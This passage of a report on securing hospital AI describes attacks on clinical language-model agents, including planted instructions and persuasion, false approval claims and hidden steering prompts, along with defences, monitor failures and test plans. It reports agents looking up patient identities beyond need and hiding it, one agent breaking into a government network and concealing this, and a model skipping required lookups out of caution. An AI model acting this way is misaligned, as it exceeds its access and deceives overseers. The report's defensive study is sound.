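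Filters were much better at blocking planted instructions than planted persuasion. For MDAgents, the best existing defence stopped both attacks that used instructions. But a false note about a specialist consensus succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best defence against it. Such a note resembles clinicians' everyday assessments, so a filter that looks for commands misses it. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted text, flagged none of the misleading passages in two other medical test sets.

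Yet when the researchers asked a model that had followed a planted passage to compare that passage with the patient's findings, it rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. They built a defence on this result:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
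3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. It ignores who supposedly made the claim.
4. Software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again.

In one case, MDAgents recommended the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After a note claiming expert consensus was planted, it recommended reassurance instead. The defence deleted the note because the findings did not support it, and MDAgents recommended zidovudine again.

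The table shows how often attacks succeeded on MedQA.

| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Checking against findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy without an attack changed by at most 0.4 points, and the checks cost about $2 per 1,000 cases. The defence helped less on free-text answers based on retrieved documents, where it cut harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%.

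An attacker who can retry succeeds much more often. When another model rewrote the planted text after seeing each answer, up to five times, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases despite the defence. Repetition alone could explain much of this. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance, at least one of six would succeed 26% of the time. A patient chatting with a bot can see its answers and retry freely, but someone who plants a line in a record may never see them.

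The defence also deletes some true statements. Adding a correct specialist note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. The loss was larger on the hardest questions, where the checking model lacked the information to confirm the note. This is a serious drawback in a hospital, because doctors ask for specialist opinions on hard cases.

False findings also pass the check. The nurse's invented blood pressure of 84 would count as an observation, and the checker would use it as evidence. Sakib and colleagues rely on checks at the source of the data to catch such changes. They tested on exam questions, which are much shorter than real records, and chose the attacker's wrong answers at random. Carefully chosen ones might pass the check more often.

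### Reading the model's internal state

Hauke and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of an attack. They used software to turn the model's internal representations into short English descriptions, then had a second model read the descriptions without seeing the original input.

A false style guide planted in 50 discharge letters made Gemma-3-27B write cheerful summaries without the diagnoses. The monitor, a second model, detected 49 of the 50 attacks from the internal descriptions but only 2 from the summaries. When a forged system message promoted the drug nifedipine instead, Gemma recommended it every time, and the monitor caught only 7 of the 50 attacks. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor flagged 6 of 50 letters with this attack and 6 of 50 clean ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

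The monitor was therefore least effective against the most successful attack. It also needs access to the model's internal representations, which a hospital using an outside company's model usually won't have. The second model's instructions described the general kinds of attack in the test, so its performance on a new kind is unknown.

### Agents that open records

A language model that can open records, order tests or send messages can do harm that never appears in its answer. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that did not require the patient's identity, along with a tool that would reveal it. They put distinctive false identifiers in 100 synthetic records to make any disclosure in the answers recognisable, and ran 374,000 trials.

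Even under the strictest of four written policies, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus looked up the identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of these trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those cases, the answer did not reveal the lookup. The most effective trick was claiming that someone had already approved the access. Under the three stricter policies, this led to unnecessary lookups 43% to 76% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request.

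The two newest commercial models did better. GPT-5.5 made unnecessary lookups in 20.9% of trials under the loosest policy, 0.5% under the next loosest and none under the two strictest. Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup, but under one policy it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required. All this pressure came from the user, so the trials didn't test how either model would respond to text planted in a record.

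The researchers also tested a gate that reviews each lookup before it happens. When DeepSeek reviewed its own requests, it wrongly allowed 0.9% of unnecessary lookups and wrongly blocked 1.3% of necessary ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them, the figures were 0% and 0.6%. The gates used the same definition of a necessary lookup as the researchers' task labels, so a hospital should expect more errors. If the software already records what kind of task it is running, a fixed rule can review the lookups without a second model.

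### A test plan

The example hospital could test its note-drafting model as follows.

1. **Build a safe copy.** Use invented patients and a record server that accepts orders without carrying them out, like the one in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). Start a fresh server for each task, as *PhysicianBench* (2026) does, so that one attack cannot affect the next test.

2. **List every source of text.** These include patients' messages, letters from other hospitals, scanned pages, images, guidelines and results from other software. Doctronic's stored summaries show that the model's own earlier output belongs on the list.

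3. **Plant each type of attack in each source.** Include persuasion as well as commands. Vary the false claim separately from its supposed author, as *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) does with 48,889 misleading passages. Choose wrong answers that are plausible and dangerous.

4. **Run two controls.** Test the same case with nothing planted, to measure ordinary errors. Then test it with a true note in the same style as the attack, to see whether the defences delete useful information.

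5. **Let the attacker adapt.** Allow several rewrites, and report success per attempt and per series of attempts. Tell the testers how the defences work.

6. **Check actions as well as words.** In one *PhysicianBench* run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered it. Under attack, a sensible answer could equally accompany a wrong order, so testers should compare the answer with the log of lookups and orders.

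7. **Grade the harm.** Report severe outcomes separately, have clinicians check a sample of the grades, and list unreadable grades on their own.

The hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. It can't rely on published results instead, because the newest commercial models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were not tested with planted documents.

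### Limits on an agent's permissions

A hospital might want its model to order tests, renew prescriptions and message patients as well as draft notes. No defence tested so far stops every injection, so the hospital should decide what a hijacked model could do. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual precautions in health care: read-only access, actions that follow fixed templates, and no more permissions than the task needs.

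| Task | Limit | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Only the patient whose note the doctor has open | Distort that patient's history |
| Look up guidelines | Only the approved library, with no web access | Exploit a false guideline that staff approved |
| Draft notes | A doctor signs, with a link from each statement to its source | Mislead a hurried doctor |
| Order tests | A fixed list, and a doctor confirms | Suggest a needless test |
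| Renew prescriptions | Same drug and dose, no controlled drugs, separate dose and interaction checks | Renew a drug that the patient should stop |
| Message patients | Approved templates, sent only to the patient concerned | Send the wrong template |
| Remember past chats | Nothing carries over until staff approve it | Repeat an error that staff missed |

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the system prompt not to open other patients' records is only more text, and the model may follow planted text instead. The software should also reject any claim of approval in a chat or document, and accept approval only from a staff member's own login.

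Some permissions are more dangerous in combination. If a model can read a patient's message, open any record and send messages outside the hospital, planted text could direct it to send one patient's record to someone else. Removing any one of these three abilities blocks that attack. The hospital could also split the work between two models. The first has no tools. It only reads the patient's message and fills in a form with fixed choices for symptoms, their duration and current drugs. The second can use tools but receives only the form. A patient could still invent a symptom, as they could with a doctor, but couldn't use the form to pass an instruction to the second model.

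## Finding out whether clinicians notice the manipulation

Many of the limits on the note-drafting model depend on a doctor signing the note or confirming the order, and suppliers of image models often promise that a clinician checks every output. How well these checks work depends on what the clinician has to notice. If an intruder has added a fake pneumothorax to an X-ray, the radiologist must see that the image is false. If a faint pattern has caused the model to make an error, the X-ray still shows the patient's actual condition, and the radiologist must reject the model's answer. If someone has given a chatbot a hidden aim, the doctor must resist arguments tailored to the patient.

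### Spotting an altered image

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained and tested a breast cancer detection network on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They used generative adversarial networks to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from others. The altered versions fooled the network on 251 of the 363 test images (69.1%) that it had first classified correctly. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it on 209 of 319.

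Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They did not have to make a diagnosis. For training, they studied 100 real images beside the altered versions and a picture of the differences. They then judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images caught, before → after training | Real images accepted, before → after training |
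|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

The averages barely support Zhou and colleagues' view that the training showed promise. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years caught more altered images, but mainly by becoming more suspicious of every image. Taking longer didn't help. The best reader finished the first mixed set in 51 minutes, while the least experienced took 136.

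The test was easier than clinical work because the readers knew from the question that some images might be false, but harder because they had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes for comparison.

Software can now generate a whole X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Not knowing the study's purpose, the radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set that included images made with ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual, only 7 of the 17 recognised that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

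Once they knew some of the images were synthetic, the radiologists told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The average was 70% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised generator. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result from another study.

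Diagnostic skill doesn't protect against these fakes. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the radiologists in Tordjman's study interpreted the findings correctly about 92% of the time on both real and synthetic films. A competent radiologist will therefore usually report a fake fracture as a fracture. Warning radiologists helped more here than with CT-GAN's erased cancers, which they mostly missed even when they knew about the tampering. One reason may be that a wholly synthetic film has clues throughout the image, such as overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs.

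### Rejecting a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may easily catch attacks that add faint noise, because the model's wrong answer won't match what the image plainly shows. Experiments that paired genuine images with false advice make this doubtful.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The experiment tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested score for the likelihood of cancer, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,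 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Doctors who have studied AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

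Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice averages include three cases where the advice was good. If the flawed advice lowered accuracy only on the other three, first-choice accuracy on those fell to about 62%. The effect on physicians who read the false advice may have been larger, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician notes.

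Doctors sometimes agree with a wrong model by coincidence, because they make the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the study neither establishes automation bias nor rules it out.

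Doctors can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases in which an AI system's advice was often poor. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. But physicians still often missed the best treatment, even though nobody had designed the advice to mislead them.

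### Resisting a persuasive assistant

Reports in October 2026 that AI can steer experienced doctors are based on *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026). The study's 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each made a series of decisions on anonymised cases with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. Under one set, the model had to steer the physician towards the correct option, and under the other, towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on both options beforehand.

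| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians whom the harmful version misled, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

The experiment compared two assistants with each other rather than with no assistant, so part of the fall in correct decisions may be the loss of good advice. Yesil (2026) also points out in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* that the deliberate steering it used is different from the errors of everyday tools. Deliberate steering is still the right thing to test for a threat model, because a dishonest supplier could do it by changing the system prompt.

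Some physicians seem to have resisted the manipulation. There were 2,485 decision points, about 11 per physician. If half came under each version and every decision had the same 49% chance of being harmful, only about six physicians would have avoided every harmful choice, but 35 did. Years of experience did not clearly explain which physicians did so.

Asking users whether they like an assistant won't reveal steering. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people making ordinary financial and emotional decisions. Advisors with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of participants still called one of these advisors helpful, compared with 87.2% for a neutral advisor.

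### What changes the result

**Experience** seems to help doctors reject a wrong answer. The mammogram study supports this, as does Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students. But experience made no clear difference in spotting synthetic X-rays or resisting Barrit's assistant. Practicing medicine teaches doctors to recognize diseases but not the mistakes image generators make, and a chatbot can adapt its argument to an expert.

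Warnings probably work better when they concern a particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. But an attacker who falsified the record might turn the light green, because all three models would rely on the same false facts.

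In the *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) experiment, pathologists judged half of the tissue images under time pressure, which increased their reliance on AI suggestions. A test that gives doctors unlimited time will therefore tend to overstate how much manipulation they notice on a busy ward.

Clinicians are often advised to read the case before seeing the AI's opinion, but the evidence for this is mixed. *From Tool to Teammate* found that clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who saw it second scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87% by itself, so seeing its opinion first mostly meant getting good advice early. If the model were manipulated, reading the case first might work better. When clinicians write down an answer before seeing the AI's opinion,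 comparing it with their final answer also shows whether the AI changed their minds.

**Access to the original data** lets a doctor check the advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from Qazi's trial in which a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The planted advice was that she had ALS, and it cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. A physician who looked for the test would have had reason to doubt the advice.

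A model's explanations are a poor substitute for the data. Bihorac also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions lowered 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to correct an AI's false classification of patients even after seeing treatment results that contradicted it.

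### What gets past a clinician who catches 60%

Suppose the example hospital's model drafts 20,000 discharge notes a year and 2% of them, or 400, contain a dangerous error. If the doctors who sign the notes catch 60% of these errors, they correct 240 notes and sign the other 160 with the error still in them, or about three a week.

The 60% is an average over different kinds of errors. Suppose half of the errors are obvious, such as a mention of pregnancy in a man's note, and doctors catch 90% of those. The other half are plausible, such as a dose that would suit a different patient, and doctors catch 30%.

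| | Errors | Caught | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Plausible | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| All | 400 | 240 | 160 |

An attacker can choose to plant only plausible errors. A doctor would then miss 70 of every 100, rather than the 40 expected from the average catch rate. A second doctor with the same skills would also help less than expected. At the average catch rate of 60%, the second doctor would miss 64 of the 160 errors the first doctor missed. Because most of those 160 are plausible, the second doctor would instead miss about 100.

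Doctors notice an obvious error because it conflicts with something they already know or can see on the screen, but to catch a plausible one they would have to look something up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Linking each statement in the draft to its source should therefore help doctors catch more errors, provided the source itself is genuine.

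### Designing a local test

The hospital could test the doctors who use its note-drafting model as follows.

1. **Use copies of old cases.** No test should put a false statement into a live record. Doctors should consent to a study of the software and learn about the planted errors afterwards.

2. **Compare three conditions.** Each doctor should write some notes without the model, some with correct drafts and some with drafts that contain a planted error. The notes written unaided show how often doctors would make the same mistake anyway. Random assignment should decide which doctor sees which version of a case, and no doctor should see a case twice.

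3. **Plant errors an attacker would choose.** A pharmacist and a doctor outside the test can write them, and should grade each for plausibility and harm. About 40 different errors would keep one unusually easy case from dominating the result.

4. **Keep the working conditions.** Doctors should have their usual software, time limits, interruptions and access to the patient's record.

5. **Count false alarms as well as catches.** A doctor who rejects every draft catches every error. The hospital should also record whether anyone who found an error reported it, because a doctor who silently corrects a dose gives the security team nothing to investigate.

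6. **Test a warning separately.** Run the first round without one, then use new cases for the second.

For an image model, the hospital needs two test sets, one of genuine films with wrong model outputs and one of altered films, because a radiologist may do well on one and badly on the other. For a chatbot, testers can secretly instruct a copy of it to argue for a wrong option, as Barrit and colleagues did.

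### How many doctors and cases

To estimate a catch rate near 60% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93

readings of drafts with planted errors. This assumes that all the readings are independent, but readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If each doctor sees m planted errors, the number has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

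where ρ measures that resemblance, from 0 to 1. The spread among the five readers in Zhou's first mixed set implies a ρ of about 0.1. With ten planted errors per doctor, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 177 readings, or 18 doctors.

Giving a few doctors more cases is a poor substitute for recruiting more doctors. With five doctors and a ρ of 0.1, the margin of error would never fall below about 14 points, however many cases they read. But if those five do all the work in a department, the hospital needs to know only about them, and 93 readings are enough.

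Comparing two rates requires a separate sample-size calculation. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a study of AI advice on lung nodules, was designed to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 10%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference required 124 readings, assuming that readings by the same radiologist were only weakly correlated. The study obtained 140, from 20 radiologists who read seven scans each. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75% after a warning would take 304 readings. If different doctors tested each version, the multiplier of 1.9 would raise that to about 58 doctors with ten planted errors each, so several hospitals might have to run the test together.

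Ten planted errors in 50 cases is one in five, far more than doctors are likely to see at work. They may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual, so the hospital should treat the measured catch rate as probably too high. Planting the same ten errors in 100 cases, spread over several weeks, would halve the share of errors but take twice as much of the doctors' time.

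## Deciding on release, watching the system in use and meeting the law

The example hospital now has test results for its two models and for the doctors who use them. Some of the results will be bad, so before anyone sees them, the hospital should decide which failures would stop a release. Otherwise a department that has waited a year for the software will be tempted to explain the failures away.

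### The release decision

The results and limits in this table are invented. The first four rows concern the model that looks for pneumothorax on X-rays, and the last four concern the model that drafts discharge notes.

| Test | Result | Rule set in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local films from outside the training archive | Finds 279 of 300 pneumothoraces | Block below 90% | Pass |
| Faint changes of up to two grey levels | Flip 85% of films | Block if payment, or skipping a human reading, depends on the score | Accept |
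| Films altered after capture | Hash check catches 50 of 50 | Block if it misses any | Pass |
| Supplier's account of its training data and base network | Complete except for the base network's data | Block if the supplier gives no account | Accept for one year |
| Questions about doses that could kill | 2 of 200 wrong | Block if any are wrong | Block |
| Planted instructions, with tools switched on | 4 of 300 open another patient's record | Block if any do | Remove that ability and retest |
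| Planted false statements | 10 of 200 produce a dangerous draft | Accept below two signed notes a year | Accept |
| A day's work without the model | Notes finished two hours late | Block if care becomes unsafe | Pass |

The 85% is less alarming than it looks because in this hospital the score only changes the order of the queue. An attacker could still push a real pneumothorax to the back, so the hospital adds a condition that a radiologist reads every film within two hours, whatever its score.

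The seventh row requires an estimate of how many dangerous notes doctors would sign each year. Planted statements produced a dangerous draft 5% of the time, and the doctors in the earlier example missed 70% of plausible errors, so about 3.5% of attempts would end in a signed note. If the hospital expects 20 attempts a year, that is 0.7 signed notes a year. The 5% comes from only 200 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 9%, which would raise the estimate to about 1.3. The 20 attempts are also a guess, and with 200 attempts at the 5% rate, the estimate would be seven. The hospital should record this guess so that staff who monitor the system know what would overturn the decision.

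The head of security, the chief pharmacist and the chief medical officer sign the release. The head of security confirms that testers independent of the supplier ran the tests as planned, and the chief pharmacist confirms the harm grades. Only the chief medical officer can accept the remaining risk, but any of the three can block the release. The department that wants the software doesn't sign. Each accepted risk has an expiry date and a condition that reopens it. For example, the acceptance of the 85% lapses on the day an insurer ties payment for CT scans to the model's score.

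### Finding the agents that nobody approved

The signatures cover two models, but staff may be using others. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security. The 72% is a share of officials, so it doesn't show how many unapproved agents a typical hospital has.

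An unapproved agent can do harm without any attacker. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

A list of purchased software might well have missed that assistant. The hospital should also search for outside apps that staff have connected to their calendars and email, network traffic to AI services, and automated guests in online meetings. Staff are more likely to admit to using an unapproved tool if they can get useful ones approved within days.

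For each model or agent, the inventory should list an owner, the approved version, everything it can read or change, and how to switch it off. An agent needs its own login, because if it uses a doctor's, the access log can't show which of them opened a record. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. His company has an interest in this advice, but it is good advice because such credentials would also limit what an intruder could do with a hijacked agent.

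Approved agents need limits too. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that broke into non-public parts of a government network this summer while researching Australian health spending. The agent also appeared to try to hide what it had done.

### Versions and stored records

Each night, software should compare the hash of the installed X-ray model with the one in the release record, and refuse to run a version that nobody approved. The note-drafting model runs on the supplier's computers, so the hospital can't check its hash. Instead, the hospital can send it the same 50 test cases every night and score the answers. A sudden change in the score suggests that the supplier has changed something, even if the contract requires notice of changes and none was given.

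For every run, the hospital should store the input exactly as the model received it, after any resizing and with any retrieved guidelines. It should also store the output, the model version, the time, the user and what the clinician then did. Comparing each of the model's drafts with the signed note reveals errors that doctors correct without reporting them. If doctors change 2% of drafted doses in most months and 6% in one month, the hospital should find out why.

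Two years is a reasonable minimum for keeping these records. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* estimates that a backdoor in a model would go unnoticed for 6 to 24 months, although that is expert judgment. The records contain a lot of patient data, so they belong on a separate server where few people can read them and nobody can edit them.

### What set off the alarm

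Suppose the X-ray model reads 1,400 films a week and normally flags 6% of them, or 84. If only chance were at work, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of

√(1,400 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 8.9

An alarm set at three standard deviations sounds when the weekly count falls below 57 or rises above 111, which would happen by chance about once in seven years. Real counts also vary with the season, so the hospital should check these limits against counts from past weeks.

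One week the model flags 126 X-rays. The hospital has just installed a new scanner, a chest surgery clinic has opened, and an insurer has started paying for CT scans only when the model flags the X-ray. Any of these changes could explain the rise.

| Check | New scanner | Changed patients | Attack on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the extra flags are | On one machine, from the day of installation | Among the new clinic's patients, on any machine | On films from one doctor or login, or films that earn someone money |
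| Pneumothoraces that radiologists confirm | No rise | A rise that matches the flags | No rise |
| Hash at capture against hash at the model | Match | Match | Differ, if the change came after capture |
| Another supplier's model on the same films | May also flag more | Also flags more | Usually flags fewer, unless the attack transfers |
| A test object scanned on each machine | Looks different on the new one | No difference | No difference, unless someone has tampered with a machine |

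The hospital should compare the hashes first, because this takes seconds and a mismatch is the strongest evidence on the list. Next, it should run a fixed set of films through the model. If the results differ from last month's, the fault is in the model or its software. Radiologists can then reread a sample of the extra flagged films.

No single check can tell an attack from an accident. A patch stuck to a detector looks like a scanner fault, and a backdoored model gives normal answers on the fixed set of test films. Accidents can also look like sabotage. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types among the problems manufacturers should watch for. It also warns that an attacker could shift a model's inputs slightly over time, which would look like ordinary drift. The hospital can test its checks by replaying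 stored films from the last time it changed a scanner.

A small attack won't set off the weekly alarm. Suppose a dishonest doctor orders 20 X-rays a week and alters three so that the model flags them. The hospital's total rises from 84 to about 87. The doctor's own count rises from about one to four, but about three in 100 honest doctors would reach four in any given week by chance. Over ten weeks, the dishonest doctor has about 40 flagged X-rays where 12 would be normal, far more than chance would explain. The hospital therefore needs to count flags for each doctor and scanner over a longer period, as well as weekly for the whole department.

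### When it is an attack

Suppose the hash check finds 12 X-rays that someone altered after capture. The hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Isolate the model and the PACS. Staff stop the model's scores from reaching the queue and block new changes to the archive, but leave the computers running, because switching them off erases evidence in memory. A named person on each shift should be able to order this without asking permission.

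2. Switch to manual work. Radiologists take films in order of clinical urgency. Since the images themselves are suspect, they should read copies taken directly from the scanners.

3. Preserve the evidence. This includes the altered films, the logs, the model file and, for a language model, its instructions and the documents it looked up. Staff record a hash of each copy and the name of everyone who handles it.

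4. Trace the patients. The first 12 films may not be the only ones, so the hospital compares hashes for every film since the intruder could first have got in. Patients who may have an untreated pneumothorax come first. Corrections also have to reach other hospitals and insurers that received the false images or reports.

5. Restore verified data. The backup must date from before the break-in and match the stored hashes. Staff close the intruder's way in before they reconnect anything.

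6. Retrain only if the attack reached the model or its training data. A model that gave wrong answers to altered films needs no retraining, but false films in the archive must not enter the next training set. Any new version goes through the release tests again.

7. Report. US hospitals must tell the manufacturer and the FDA within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a death, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. If an intruder has seen patients' data, HIPAA generally allows the hospital at most 60 days to inform them.

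Step 4 is harder if the model itself was corrupt, because every patient it assessed might be affected. At 200 films a day, eight months of use comes to 48,000 films. If the hospital has kept the films, it can run them through the last version it trusts and reread only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3%, radiologists have 1,440 films to check. The method fails if the older version has the same backdoor.

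Switching off a model has drawbacks too, and an attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown could cause one on purpose. If the hash check finds no changes to the images, the hospital might keep the X-ray model running during an investigation, since radiologists read every film anyway. But it should immediately switch off a model that sets insulin doses.

### What the law demands

The table gives the position in December 2026.

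| Law or programme | Who must act | Evidence it demands | Testing against attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet | A plan for fixing weaknesses, secure development processes and a list of software components | Only advised, in guidance |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, and suppliers that handle their patient data | A risk analysis, written policies and records of system activity | Not mentioned |
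| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documents on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measures required "where appropriate", but not yet in force |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | The company in the pilot | Agreement with clinicians' decisions and monthly reports | No published requirement |

### US device law

Section 524B requires manufacturers to supply regular updates for known unacceptable weaknesses and to fix critical ones as soon as possible. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the current guidance, treats even a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet. The X-ray model is therefore almost certainly covered, but the duties are its maker's, not the hospital's.

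The FDA guidance recommends scanning for known vulnerabilities, fuzz testing (feeding the software malformed input) and penetration testing (trying to break in). It also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example every year. In FDA guidance, "should" means suggested but not required. A hospital can still ask for the penetration test report, which ought to include how independent the testers were and the test's scope, length, methods and results.

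A retrained model may get less security review than it needs. The FDA lists an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections unaltered as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Manufacturers can submit much less security evidence for such changes. A retrained model fits that description even if someone has poisoned the new training data. The agency says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, but it may not yet know about the poisoning. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) also lets manufacturers agree on some future changes to AI devices with the agency in advance, which can avoid a new submission for each one. A hospital should therefore repeat its own tests after every retraining.

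The FDA's most specific advice on attacks against models is still a draft, dated January 2025. It covers data poisoning, evasion, model theft and backdoors. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their testing deals with such risks, and sets fuzz and penetration testing as the minimum. Neither test is likely to find an adversarial example. An X-ray with a faint pattern added is still a valid file, so a fuzz test won't flag it, and penetration testers usually look for ways into the system unless someone asks them to attack the model. The draft tells manufacturers only to "consider" adversarial training. According to the draft, the FDA also doesn't generally require a performance monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which manufacturers show that a device is equivalent to an existing product.

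Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing this draft a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October. It also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is neither final nor draft guidance. It contains 26 questions, including some on monitoring after release and on agents.

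The note-drafting model may fall outside all of these requirements, because software that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device. The top threat in the hospital's scoring involved this model, yet the hospital's main protections are its contract with the supplier and HIPAA.

### HIPAA's integrity duty

The Security Rule requires organisations to protect patient records from improper alteration. It also calls for an electronic way to confirm that nobody has altered the data without authority, such as a hash check. This second part is "addressable", which means that an organisation can comply with an equivalent measure, or none, if it documents why the check would not be reasonable.

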